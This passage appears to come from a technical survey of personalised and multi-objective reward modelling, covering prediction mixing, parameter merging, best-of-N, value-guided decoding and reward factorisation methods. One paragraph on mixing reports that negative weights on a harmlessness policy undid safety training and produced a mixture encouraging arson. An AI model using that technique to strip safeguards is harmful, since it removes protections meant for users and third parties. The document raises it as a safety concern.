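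*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a way to correct errors like this. The system writes many partial responses in parallel and gives each a weight. At each step, it copies the partial responses with high weights and drops those with low ones. If 100 partial responses begin in the proportions above, about 86 start with the shared word. At the next step, the policies assign different probabilities to A and B, which multiplies the weight of those 86 by about 0.43 and raises C's share of the total weight to the correct 27%. Using more partial responses makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. The method can also combine models that divide text into different tokens, by working with bytes.

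### Results from mixing

Shi and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When the three objectives were weighted equally, mixing the models' predictions achieved 12.8% more reward overall than merging their parameters. Mixing also beat merging for every pair of objectives. Compared with training a separate model for each weighting of the objectives, mixing generally did better on Reddit summaries but worse at balancing harmlessness with humour.

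Mixing can also combine models that can't be merged. Another experiment mixed a 7-billion-parameter model trained for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. The table lists the weights in the same order as the models.

| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
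| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General-quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Weights (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Weights (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The mixture was better at coding than the coding model itself when most of the weight was on that model, but worse than any of the three models when the weights were roughly equal. These models don't meet the conditions of the derivation, because they vary in size and the coding model learned from example answers instead of a reward. A developer who mixes models like these should test each set of weights before offering it to users.

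Even when the conditions nearly hold, the guarantee is weak for long answers. Shi and colleagues prove that if the trained policies are imperfect, the mixture's shortfall is at most 2 · e^C · L, where C limits how far the policies are from the starting model and L is the largest error in the log-probability of any response. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, so the bound is 6 or more.

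Mixing also works with negative weights, which is a safety concern. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture encouraged a user who asked about burning down a house. A model merged at the same weights only repeated one word. Someone who can mix the predictions of a safety-trained model may therefore be able to reverse that safety training without training anything.

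### Steering a model with rewards

A developer can also leave the starting model unchanged and use rewards to influence what users see. The simplest way is best-of-N, which returns the sampled response with the highest w · φ for that user. The scores in φ don't depend on the user, so if two people send the same prompt, the system can reuse the scored responses and apply different weights.

If the starting model writes each of the three vaccine responses a third of the time, a user who prefers A gets it with probability 1 − (2/3)^N. This is 80% for N = 4 and over 99% for N = 16. But if the model wrote A only 1% of the time, 16 attempts would produce it just 15% of the time, and a 90% chance would take 230 attempts. Best-of-N therefore works well for choosing among responses the model already writes often and poorly for unusual preferences. Increasing N also gives the system more chances to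 find a response the reward model overrates.

An advantage of best-of-N is that it doesn't need a weighted sum. It can rank finished responses by any formula, including the Chebyshev shortfall.

Value augmented sampling, which Han, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the reward while the model is still writing. They train a value function, which takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will get if the starting model completes it. At each step, the system adjusts the probability of the next token:

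new probability ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · exp(V(text so far + token) / β)

To handle several objectives, the developer trains a value function for each and sets V to the weighted sum of these functions. Han and colleagues report results comparable to best-of-128 sampling, using less computation.

Predicting the average reward introduces its own error. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), A is worth 2.4 and B 0.6, so their shared opening word has an average value of 1.5. But a system that can steer the rest of the response will usually go on to write A, so the opening is worth more than 1.5. If β = 1 and the starting model gives each response a probability of one third, using the average gives A a probability of 63% instead of 68%.

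In *PAD* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues train one model to score possible next tokens based on a written description of the user's preferences. This avoids a separate value function for each objective, but the model has to work with descriptions that weren't in its training data. Lee and colleagues describe a 2026 method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding, that doesn't require the user's preferences. It recalculates the worst-case weights at every step and steers the response to do well under them.

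### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for K objectives. The training column excludes the reward models used to train the policies. Every policy needs these models unless it learns directly from preference pairs.

| Method | Training | In memory during use | Work for each response | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned policy | One policy | One model | One model runs for each token | Parameters |
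| Merging parameters | K policies | One merged model for each set of weights | One model runs for each token | Parameters, with the same architecture and starting model |
| Mixing predictions | K policies | K models | K models run for each token | All next-token probabilities |
| Value functions | K value functions | Starting model and value functions | Starting model runs and value functions score candidates for each token | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
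| Best-of-N | K reward models | Starting model and reward models | N responses to write and score | Finished responses |

Training a separate policy for each objective can take more compute than training one conditioned policy. For two objectives, Lee and colleagues needed 18.53 GPU hours to train the policies for Rewarded Soups, about twice as many as for their conditioned policy, MAESTRO. Separate policies make more sense if suitable ones already exist or if the developer expects to add objectives, since each new objective needs only one more training run.

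The memory needed depends on how the developer stores the policies. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so mixing three of them takes about 42 gigabytes. Shi and colleagues reduce this by using small adapters on one shared model. A merged model needs no more memory than an ordinary one, but users who weight the objectives differently need different merged models. A conditioned policy that takes the weights in the prompt can serve all of these users from one copy.

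Liu, Guo and colleagues report that mixing two models doubles both decoding time and memory use. Running the models on separate machines could reduce the delay, though not the total computation. The researchers suggest using mixing to find a promising setting, then training a single model at that setting, which would suit a company that wants one compromise for everybody. Best-of-N can generate its responses in parallel, but the user can't see any text until the system has finished and scored all of them. The other methods can show each word as they produce it.

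When a company rents a model from another firm, its level of access may determine which method it can use. If it receives only finished text, best-of-N is the only option in the table. It can also use value functions if it receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

Mixing predictions consistently gives better results than merging parameters. Rame and colleagues found this in image captioning, and Liu, Guo and colleagues found it in their setting too. But merging has improved. Bone Soups (2025) trains its policies on mixed rewards, such as 70% harmlessness and 30% helpfulness, and adjusts the merging weights to compensate. This table gives the weighted reward that Lee and colleagues measured for each method, averaged over different sets of weights.

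| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.976 | 0.995 | 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 | 1.232 | 0.645 |
| MAESTRO | 1.320 | 1.505 | 0.604 |

The conditioned policy does clearly better on the first two tasks. On summaries, Bone Soups is slightly ahead, by about as much as results varied between training runs. Lee and colleagues developed MAESTRO themselves. They didn't test mixing predictions, value functions or best-of-N, so it's unclear whether mixing predictions would match a good conditioned policy. Mixing takes more compute, so it would have to produce noticeably better responses to be worth using where a conditioned policy is available.

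## How can a user's weights be learned from a few choices?

Merging policies, mixing their predictions and ranking finished responses all require the user's preference weights to be known. Few people could state their weights, and nobody could state them for base reward functions that have no names. In 2025, three teams proposed nearly the same method for inferring the weights from a person's choices. The three versions are PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation) by Shenfeld and colleagues, the reward-feature model by Barreto and colleagues, and LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) by Bose and colleagues.

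### Learning the functions and the weights together

The training data are ordinary preference pairs with a label for the rater. For rater u, write d for the scores of the preferred response minus the scores of the rejected one:

d = φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, rater u makes the recorded choice with probability σ(w_u · d). Training jointly fits a scoring network φ and a list of weights for each rater by minimising the sum of −log σ(w_u · d) over all recorded choices. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each rater before summing across raters, so a rater who labels thousands of pairs counts as much as one who labels four.

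The scoring network is a language model whose last layer outputs several numbers instead of one. Barreto and colleagues train an entire 2-billion-parameter model. Bose and colleagues freeze an existing reward model in their experiments and train only a linear layer on its 4,096-number embeddings. With six base functions, that layer has 24,576 parameters shared by all raters, and each rater adds six weights.

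The base functions φ and the weights w are hard to learn together because both are unknown and the formula multiplies them. Reversing the sign of every weight and every base function in a good solution gives another that is equally good, but the point halfway between them gives every response a reward of zero. Because bad solutions separate the good ones, the result depends on where training starts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that performance varied considerably from run to run when they started from random values.

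PReF therefore starts from the table of choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. In the vaccine example, the reader who prefers depth and the reader who prefers brevity each have a row. An entry is 1 if the reader picks the first response named in the pair and −1 if the reader picks the second.

| Reader | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers depth | 1 | 1 | −1 |
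| Prefers brevity | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The second row is the first row multiplied by −1, so a single pattern across the columns, (1, 1, −1), describes the whole table, with a multiplier of 1 for the first reader and −1 for the second. Singular value decomposition finds patterns like this in a large table and lists them in order of strength. Shenfeld and colleagues keep the strongest few. They use the multipliers as the raters' starting weights and the patterns as the starting score differences. They then train both the weights and the score differences to fit the recorded choices, because real tables are noisy and mostly empty.

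### Why the weights have no fixed meaning

The pattern in that table runs from depth at one end to brevity at the other. It doesn't measure either one separately, yet it accounts for every choice. In general, a developer can blend the base functions with any invertible matrix M and leave every reward unchanged:

w · φ = (M⁻ᵀ w) · (M φ)

In the vaccine example, a developer could replace depth and brevity with two new functions, depth plus brevity and depth minus brevity. Response A then scores (3, 3), B scores (3, −3) and C scores (2.4, 0). A user whose weights were (0.8, 0.2) now has weights of (0.5, 0.3), but the rewards are still 2.4, 0.6 and 1.2. Weights from two training runs therefore aren't comparable.

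Scale is the simplest case. Doubling every base function and halving every weight leaves their weighted sum unchanged, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the functions or the weights tended to grow very large, which harmed the results. They added a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty discourages extreme values but doesn't determine what each function represents, because rotating the weights doesn't change their size. Over ten training runs, results varied more without the penalty. They also varied more without the starting values from the table, especially for new users.

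Bose and colleagues instead require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so the weights lie on a simplex. This fixes the scale and rules out many of the alternative solutions, including the weights of (0.5, 0.3) above. It also means that LoRe can't represent a user who dislikes a dimension. Suppose a second one-sentence answer about vaccines is as brief as B but more technical. With depth and brevity as the base functions, no LoRe user could prefer B, although a reader put off by technical language would. Training can get round this by learning a separate base function that rewards plain language, but the model has only a small number of base functions.

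### Adapting to a new user

With the base functions frozen, PReF estimates a new user's w by maximising

Σ log σ(w · d) − (β / 2) · ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the user's choices, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and β sets the strength of the penalty (a different β from the one that limits how far a policy moves). Without the penalty, this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

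For example, take depth and brevity as the base functions and start from w = (0, 0), so that every choice has a predicted probability of 0.50. The user picks B over A, which gives d = (−3, 3), and B over C, which gives d = (−1.2, 1.8). Each choice pulls the weights in the direction of its d, with a strength of 1 − σ(w · d), the probability that the model gave to the option the user rejected. Leaving out the penalty for now, the total pull is

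0.5 · (−3, 3) + 0.5 · (−1.2, 1.8) = (−2.1, 2.4)

A step of 0.1 in this direction gives w = (−0.21, 0.24). Then w · d for the first choice is 0.63 + 0.72 = 1.35, and the predicted probability of choosing B over A rises from 0.50 to 0.79. The predicted probability of choosing B over C rises to 0.66.

More steps would make the weights grow without limit, because larger weights always make these two choices look more certain. A penalty stops this.

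| Estimate | Weights (depth, brevity) | B over A | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step | (−0.21, 0.24) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Final, with penalty β = 1 | (−0.41, 0.52) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Final, with LoRe's restriction | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The negative weight on depth is a guess. A user with weights of (0.2, 0.8), who likes depth a little, would usually make the same two choices. In both pairs so far, the response with more depth was also less brief, so the choices can't distinguish a dislike of depth from a strong preference for brevity.

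Adaptation is much more reliable than the original training because the problem is now convex. With φ fixed, w · d is linear in w, and −log σ of a linear function is convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so moving steadily downhill leads to the lowest point, and the penalty makes that point unique. Barreto and colleagues give this as a main reason for preferring a weighted sum to more flexible models of a user, since the method has to work every time it runs on a new user's handful of examples.

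If the weights start at zero, all responses have a reward of zero before the user's first answer, so best-of-N would choose among them at random. A developer could instead centre the penalty on the average rater's weights, so that a new user gets responses suited to the average rater until their answers suggest different preferences.

### Choosing the next question

Some questions reveal more than others. PReF measures what the answers so far have pinned down with the matrix

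H = Σ σ′(w · d) · d dᵀ + β · I

Here I is the identity matrix, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 when the model gives both responses an equal chance of being chosen and close to 0 when it gives one of them a probability near 1. The uncertainty about a possible question with score difference d is √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), and PReF selects the question with the largest uncertainty. The uncertainty is high when the two responses differ a lot in a direction that earlier questions haven't tested.

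In the vaccine example, add a response D that scores 2 on both dimensions and a response E that scores 0 on both. With β = 1 and no answers yet, the uncertainty is 4.2 for A against B and 2.8 for D against E, so PReF asks about A and B first. Suppose the user picks B. The uncertainty for A against B falls to 2.5, but it stays at 2.8 for D against E, because the first answer compared depth with brevity and gave no information about how much the user cares about the two together. D against E is now the best question among these five responses. Asking about A and B again would only give a more precise estimate of which dimension the user prefers.

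PReF can calculate the ideal difference in scores and then steer a language model to write two responses that come close to it, so it isn't limited to existing responses. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by this rule gave predictions as good as those from more than 40 random questions. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this result, because Shenfeld and colleagues replaced the tightest known range for the user's true weights with one that is easier to compute but whose width grows exponentially with the number of base functions. The rule for choosing questions doesn't use that width, so it may work well even when the range is too wide to be informative.

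The rule can also waste questions if it starts from a confident but mistaken estimate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied this problem in robotics, again with rewards of the form w · φ. A person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, but neglects how close the cup comes to somebody nearby. The robot then infers a misleading weight for that distance and uses its first questions to correct it. Their method keeps the estimates for features that the person demonstrated carefully, resets the neglected ones to unknown, and sets the irrelevant ones close to zero. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. A chatbot that guessed a user's weights from an account profile could have the same problem.

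### More raters or more labels?

The new user's questions are only part of the cost, because the developer must first pay raters to label the training data. Barreto and colleagues worked out how the error depends on the number of raters m and the number of choices n that each one makes. They compare a model's average loss on the training data with its average loss over the whole population of users. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

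(1 / 3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · (V_within / n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is how much the loss, which runs from 0 to 1, varies between choices by the same person, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between people. Adding raters shrinks both terms, but collecting more labels from each rater shrinks only the V_within term. If 100 raters happen to be untypical of the population, a million labels from each will describe those 100 people precisely but leave the developer just as wrong about everyone else.

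The next table shows the bound for δ = 0.05, with V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01 chosen for illustration.

| Raters | Choices by each | Total choices | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.044 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Doubling the number of raters helps far more than doubling the number of labels from each rater. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a newly sampled rater.

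A developer can't follow that advice exactly, because the formula describes a model chosen before seeing the data. A factorised model has to estimate weights for each rater, and one choice can't determine six weights. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to trained models by adding a term for the model's flexibility, and they present the result as a guide to the trade-off. It seems sensible, then, for a developer to recruit widely and ask each person for a few choices rather than just one.

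The experiments only partly support the theory. Accuracy on new users improved as the number of simulated raters rose from 20 to 100. But the number of labels per rater stayed roughly constant, so the total amount of training grew too. The experiment therefore can't show that adding raters is better than collecting more labels from the same raters.

### Thirteen features and 500 new users

For these experiments, Barreto and colleagues built synthetic users so that they could control the users' tastes. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a response, which gives 8,192 possible users, and always picked the response with the higher total score across these features. Some features were simple, such as the response's length or its share of adverbs. Others required more understanding of language, such as the share of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt.

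The model learned 32 base functions from the choices of 60 raters on the UltraFeedback dataset, then adapted to 500 new users. It was never given the 13 features. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the new users' choices between unfamiliar responses.

| Choices used for adaptation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
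| 90 | 79.0% |

Ten choices are enough for about 70% accuracy, and later ones add little. Oddly, accuracy rises much faster between five and ten choices than before or after. Barreto and colleagues added the results for one, three and five choices as an extension of the original experiment, so a difference between runs may explain part of the jump. The figure for 30 choices is also uncertain by almost 8 percentage points either way. The synthetic users were perfectly consistent, so the 21% error rate that remains after 90 choices comes entirely from the model.

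Knowing which rater made each choice during training seems to matter. Barreto and colleagues also trained a pooled reward model, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer to ten choices from each new user. The refitted model did no better than the unadapted pooled model. They conclude that features learned without knowing who chose what don't capture how people differ. Some of the failure could also come from fitting 1,024 weights to ten choices, whereas the reward-feature model had only 32 weights.

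In another test, the raters and the new users came from populations with different tastes. The reward-feature model lost some accuracy, but the pooled model lost much more. This matters because paid raters are rarely a random sample of a product's users.

### How many base functions?

More base functions can describe more kinds of user, but each one adds a weight to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. With 40 answers from each new user, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions. The strength of the patterns in the table of choices levelled off at about the same number, so a developer might be able to choose the number of base functions from that table before any training.

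However, the six functions may describe language models better than they describe people, because a language model supplied most of the choices in this experiment by playing the participants. If it can reproduce only a few of the ways in which people differ, a few functions will be enough to describe its choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a dataset with known answers. They defined seven attributes, each with two opposite traits such as wordy and concise, and had a language model play 84 users with two traits each. With fewer than ten answers, PReF improved on a pooled reward model by 10 to 15% on both datasets, measured by how well a model separates choices for the first response from choices for the second. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. GPT-4 labelled the learned functions by comparing their highest- and lowest-scoring responses.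 Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the attributes that had generated the data, so learned functions can sometimes be named afterwards. Apart from a small study with volunteers, language models played the users throughout.

### Seen and unseen users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on new pairs of responses judged by both seen users, whose earlier choices were in the training data, and unseen users, for whom they estimated only the weights. In the PersonalLLM dataset, ten reward models score each response, and Bose and colleagues made synthetic users by mixing those scores. The Reddit choices come from 40 paid workers who compared summaries, and the PRISM choices come from its real participants.

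| Data | Pooled, seen | Pooled, unseen | LoRe, seen | LoRe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 86.3% | 86.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 93.2% | 93.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Reddit, 100 choices per seen worker | 60.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per seen worker | 63.2% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 64.0% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

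LoRe predicts unseen users' preferences about as well as seen users', so the base functions carry over to people whose data wasn't used to train them. Its advantage is largest where users differ most.

The PersonalLLM test favours LoRe. Bose and colleagues gave the synthetic users non-negative weights that sum to 1, exactly the form that LoRe assumes, so the test couldn't reveal any harm from ruling out dislikes. They also paired each user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which makes the choices easier to predict than choices between responses with similar scores.

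The Reddit results are more modest. Raising the number of training choices from 100 to 150 per worker cut LoRe's lead on unseen workers from 6.2 points to 2.4. Part of the 6.2-point lead may therefore reflect how well each model learns from scarce data rather than how well it captures personal taste. Each unseen worker supplied 50 choices, which is more than most chatbot users would be willing to make.

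The most encouraging result is on PRISM, where LoRe gained 10 points over the pooled model on unseen users after training on an average of fewer than four choices per person from 643 others. This fits the theory that it is better to have many raters with a few labels each. It is also surprising, because Barreto and colleagues got less than 60% accuracy from five choices by a perfectly consistent user. Real tastes may have fewer than 13 dimensions, or may cluster in a way that makes a new user's tastes easier to infer.

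### Giving each user an adapter

A short list of weights is a tight description of a person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, proposed a looser one in March 2025. Their method changes the parameters inside the reward model for each user. A layer's parameters become

Θ_u = Θ₀ + B A_u

where Θ₀ is the original layer, B is a thin matrix that all users share, and A_u is a thin matrix that belongs to user u. As in LambdaMix, the product of two thin matrices is a low-rank adapter. B holds the directions in which the layer may change, and A_u says how far to go along them. A change inside the network can affect the reward in complicated ways, so the users' rewards no longer have to be weighted sums of the same few scores.

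The price is many more personal parameters. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the adapters have a width of 8. Then A_u contains 32,768 numbers, compared with six weights in PReF. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed from each user grows in proportion to

k · (d₁ / N + d₂)

where k is the width, d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the layer and N is the number of users. The cost of learning B is spread over everyone, but each user still bears the cost of their own A_u. A fully separate adapter for each user would replace d₁/N with d₁. For a square layer, sharing B therefore at most halves the requirement, and most of the saving over retraining the whole layer comes from using thin matrices at all.

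Their analysis also quantifies the error from assuming that users have something in common. If the ideal changes for different users don't all lie along k shared directions, a further error of about (T/N)^(1/4) remains, where T measures what those directions leave out, summed over users. More choices from the same users don't reduce this error, and reducing T/N, the average left out per user, by a factor of 10,000 reduces it only by a factor of 10.

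Liu and colleagues tested the method on the five most prolific Reddit workers, with 5,373 training comparisons from each. With Llama 3 8B, their best version predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The gains are small, and the versions that achieved them began with some training on everyone's pooled choices. The experiment included no new users. The method looks better suited to a few people or organisations with a long record of choices than to someone who has just answered ten questions.

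### When is a weighted sum enough?

Suppose a user wants a balanced answer about vaccines and picks C over both A and B. The two score differences are (−1.8, 1.2) and (1.2, −1.8), which add up to (−0.6, −0.6). Logistic regression starting from zero therefore makes both weights negative, which implies that the user dislikes both depth and brevity. These weights fit the two choices but give the absurd prediction that the user would prefer E, which has neither depth nor brevity, to C. This error is impossible with LoRe, but the best weights it can find are (0.5, 0.5), which still score A and B above C.

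A third base function that scored each response by the lower of its depth and brevity would solve the problem. The scoring network could learn such a function, because the formula has to be linear only in the weights and φ can be as complicated as the network allows. It could also learn tastes that vary with the prompt, because the prompt is an input to φ too. But the network will learn these functions only if enough raters share the taste.

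The formula could fit any set of raters exactly if it had as many base functions as raters, since each rater could have their own function, but it then wouldn't help predict what anyone new would choose. The method assumes that a few functions learned from some people are enough for everyone else. A user with a taste that no rater showed will get poor predictions however many questions they answer. Synthetic users who choose by a weighted sum can't test this assumption, so the Reddit and PRISM results are better evidence than the much higher scores on PersonalLLM.

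### Do people's weights stay the same?

Adaptation treats all of a user's answers as evidence about one fixed w. Suppose somebody in a hurry picks B over A ten times, then has a free afternoon and wants the long explanation, A. The estimate will favour B until the user has also picked A over B ten times. A system could count old answers less, but it would have less data to learn from. None of the three factorisation papers measures whether weights estimated in one week predict the same person's choices in the next.

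Answers can also be inconsistent because people notice different things on different occasions. Merker and colleagues model this by multiplying each weight in the Bradley-Terry formula by an attention factor, which is 0 if the person ignored that feature. A choice alone can't show whether someone doesn't care about a feature or just overlooked it, so they tell people which features to look at before each question. In a user study, this made the recovered rewards more accurate. The method would be easy to copy for named dimensions such as brevity, but the system couldn't tell the user what to look for if the dimension were a learned function with no name.

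### Must raters judge the same responses?

PReF's starting table links two raters only through response pairs that both have judged. PRISM has no such pairs, because participants held their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had to add 50 synthetic choices per prompt, and they call the lack of overlapping human judgements a major obstacle.

LoRe's results on PRISM suggest that users' weights can be learned to some extent even when raters judge different responses. Its frozen embeddings place similar responses close together, so a user's choice about one long medical answer helps predict their choice about another. But when raters have no responses in common, a user's own preferences are easily confused with the effect of the topics they ask about. If a nurse asks only medical questions and prefers long answers, she may like long answers in general, or everyone may like long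 answers to medical questions. A developer who collects new data could separate these explanations by having every rater judge a small common set of responses as well as the ones from their own conversations.

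## What if a user is not a set of weights?

Reward factorisation describes each user by a short list of weights on functions that all users share. Other methods describe a user by a hidden vector, an ideal response, a few extra inputs to the language model, or a paragraph of plain English. Some of these are weighted sums in another form, and the rest don't clearly predict people's choices any better.

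### A distribution over a hidden vector

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) summarise a user's choices in a vector z and give it to the reward model as an extra input. The reward, r(x, y, z), doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For the vaccine question, the reward model could score response C highest at one value of z and response A highest at another.

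A network called an encoder produces z. It reads several choices by the same user, each in the form of embeddings of the two responses, and combines them with an attention layer. For each entry in z it outputs a mean and a variance, so it can express doubt about a user who has answered only one question. In variational preference learning (VPL), the encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

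E_{z∼q}[ log σ(r(x, preferred, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) ] − β · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for the user and p is a standard normal distribution, the same for everyone. The first term rewards the model for predicting the user's choices. The second penalises differences between q and p, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. For one entry with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty before multiplying by β is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is 2.3 for m = 2 and s = 0.5, and zero for m = 0 and s = 1, when the entry carries no information about the user.

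A new user needs no fitting, because one pass through the encoder turns their choices into z. But the encoder must first learn to interpret choices. As the number of users grew, Poddar and colleagues had to show it each training example four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices.

They also found that different values of z ended up with rewards of very different sizes. If someone always picks A over B, a reward gap of 5 gives that choice a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 50 gives it practically 100%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Training a single policy for all users would then mostly optimise for those with the largest rewards. They therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the response beats other responses for that user. The table shows this for the reader with weights of (0.8, 0.2), before and after multiplying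 all the rewards by 10.

| Response | Reward | Average win probability | Reward × 10 | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.81 | 24 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.44 | 12 | 0.50 |

The new scores lie between 0 and 1. They amount to a Borda count with one voter, so they keep that user's ranking, but the gaps between scores depend on which alternatives the developer includes.

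Poddar and colleagues tested complete policies only in simulated control tasks. In one, different users wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze. With an ordinary reward model, the agent settled on a wrong destination. With VPL, it did nearly as well as an agent that was told each user's goal. Choosing informative questions halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

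The language experiments involved training reward models but no chatbot, and all the users were synthetic. In a dataset called Pets, two users agree on their favourite and least favourite of four animals but disagree about the middle two. Given one to four of a user's earlier choices, VPL predicted every choice correctly, while a single reward model was right on 63% of the disputed pairs. A harder dataset, UF-P, uses the separate quality ratings in UltraFeedback to create two or four types of user, such as one that always prefers the more helpful response and another that always prefers the more honest one. VPL beat a single reward model here by 8 to 29 percentage points, and it stayed ahead when a quarter of the user's earlier answers were wrong.

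### When the reward model ignores the vector

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) repeated these tests with newer base models and found that VPL often gave every user the same z. This failure, called posterior collapse, is well known in other models that learn hidden vectors. It turns a personalised reward model back into a single-audience one without any visible error. Kim and Kim detect it by counting the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. With four types of user, they found no such entries for either base model at any of three values of β.

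They suggest two causes. Users' choices are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which is enough to predict many choices without information about the user. Once the reward model stops using z, departing from p is still penalised but no longer improves predictions, so the encoder drifts towards m = 0 and s = 1 for every user.

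A weaker penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. With two types of user and Llama 3.2 3B, 0% of the entries were active at β = 3 × 10⁻⁷, 88% at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 14% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the penalty were the only cause, the lowest β should have kept the most entries active.

Kim and Kim found a remedy by looking at what a healthy encoder does. They took a user's choices, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every pair, and fed this imaginary opposite user to the encoder. When VPL was working on Pets, the means changed sign and the variances stayed the same. When it had collapsed, neither changed. Their method, swap-guided preference learning, adds a loss that asks for the healthy pattern:

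½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

where μ is the list of means, ℓ is the list of log-variances, cos measures whether two lists point the same way, and η sets the balance between the terms. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction. An encoder that gives everyone the same non-zero mean pays the full penalty on the first term.

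Reward factorisation has this symmetry automatically because its reward is a weighted sum. If a new user's choices are all reversed, every d changes sign, so the penalised logistic regression in PReF returns −w instead of w. Its uncertainty matrix H stays the same. Kim and Kim are in effect training a flexible network to have the same symmetry.

They make two further changes. One lets z follow a more complex distribution than a bell curve, while keeping the information that reverses under a swap separate from the information that doesn't. The other lets the reward model rely more on z when the signal about the user is strong. The full method added less than 2% to the GPU hours.

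The table compares accuracy on UF-P. Poddar and colleagues used GPT-2 and Llama 2, and Kim and Kim used the two Llama 3 models, with β set to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

| Base model | Types of user | Single reward | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% | – |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
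| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The swap-guided version gains 4 to 5 points with four types of user, where VPL had collapsed, but only about 1 point with two types. With two types, VPL did no better than a single reward even though about 90% of the entries in its user vectors were active, so collapse can't explain that failure. A vector can vary between users without helping to predict their choices.

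The two teams' results for two types are also hard to reconcile. Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the types disagree. If both types are equally common, a single reward is right about one type and wrong about the other on every such pair, so it should score 50%, as theirs roughly did. A single reward can score 62% only if the types agree on some pairs or one type supplied more of the labels. The datasets have the same name but probably contain different pairs.

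### Distance from an ideal response

A preference for answers that are neither too long nor too short is hard to express as a weighted sum. If answers A, B and C have lengths 4, 0 and 2, a positive weight on length makes A the user's favourite, a negative weight makes it B, and no choice of weight makes it C.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a model from psychology in which every person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used ideal points to describe people with differing preferences. For example, if responses differ only in length, the reward for a response of length ℓ is −(ℓ − a)², where a is the user's ideal length.

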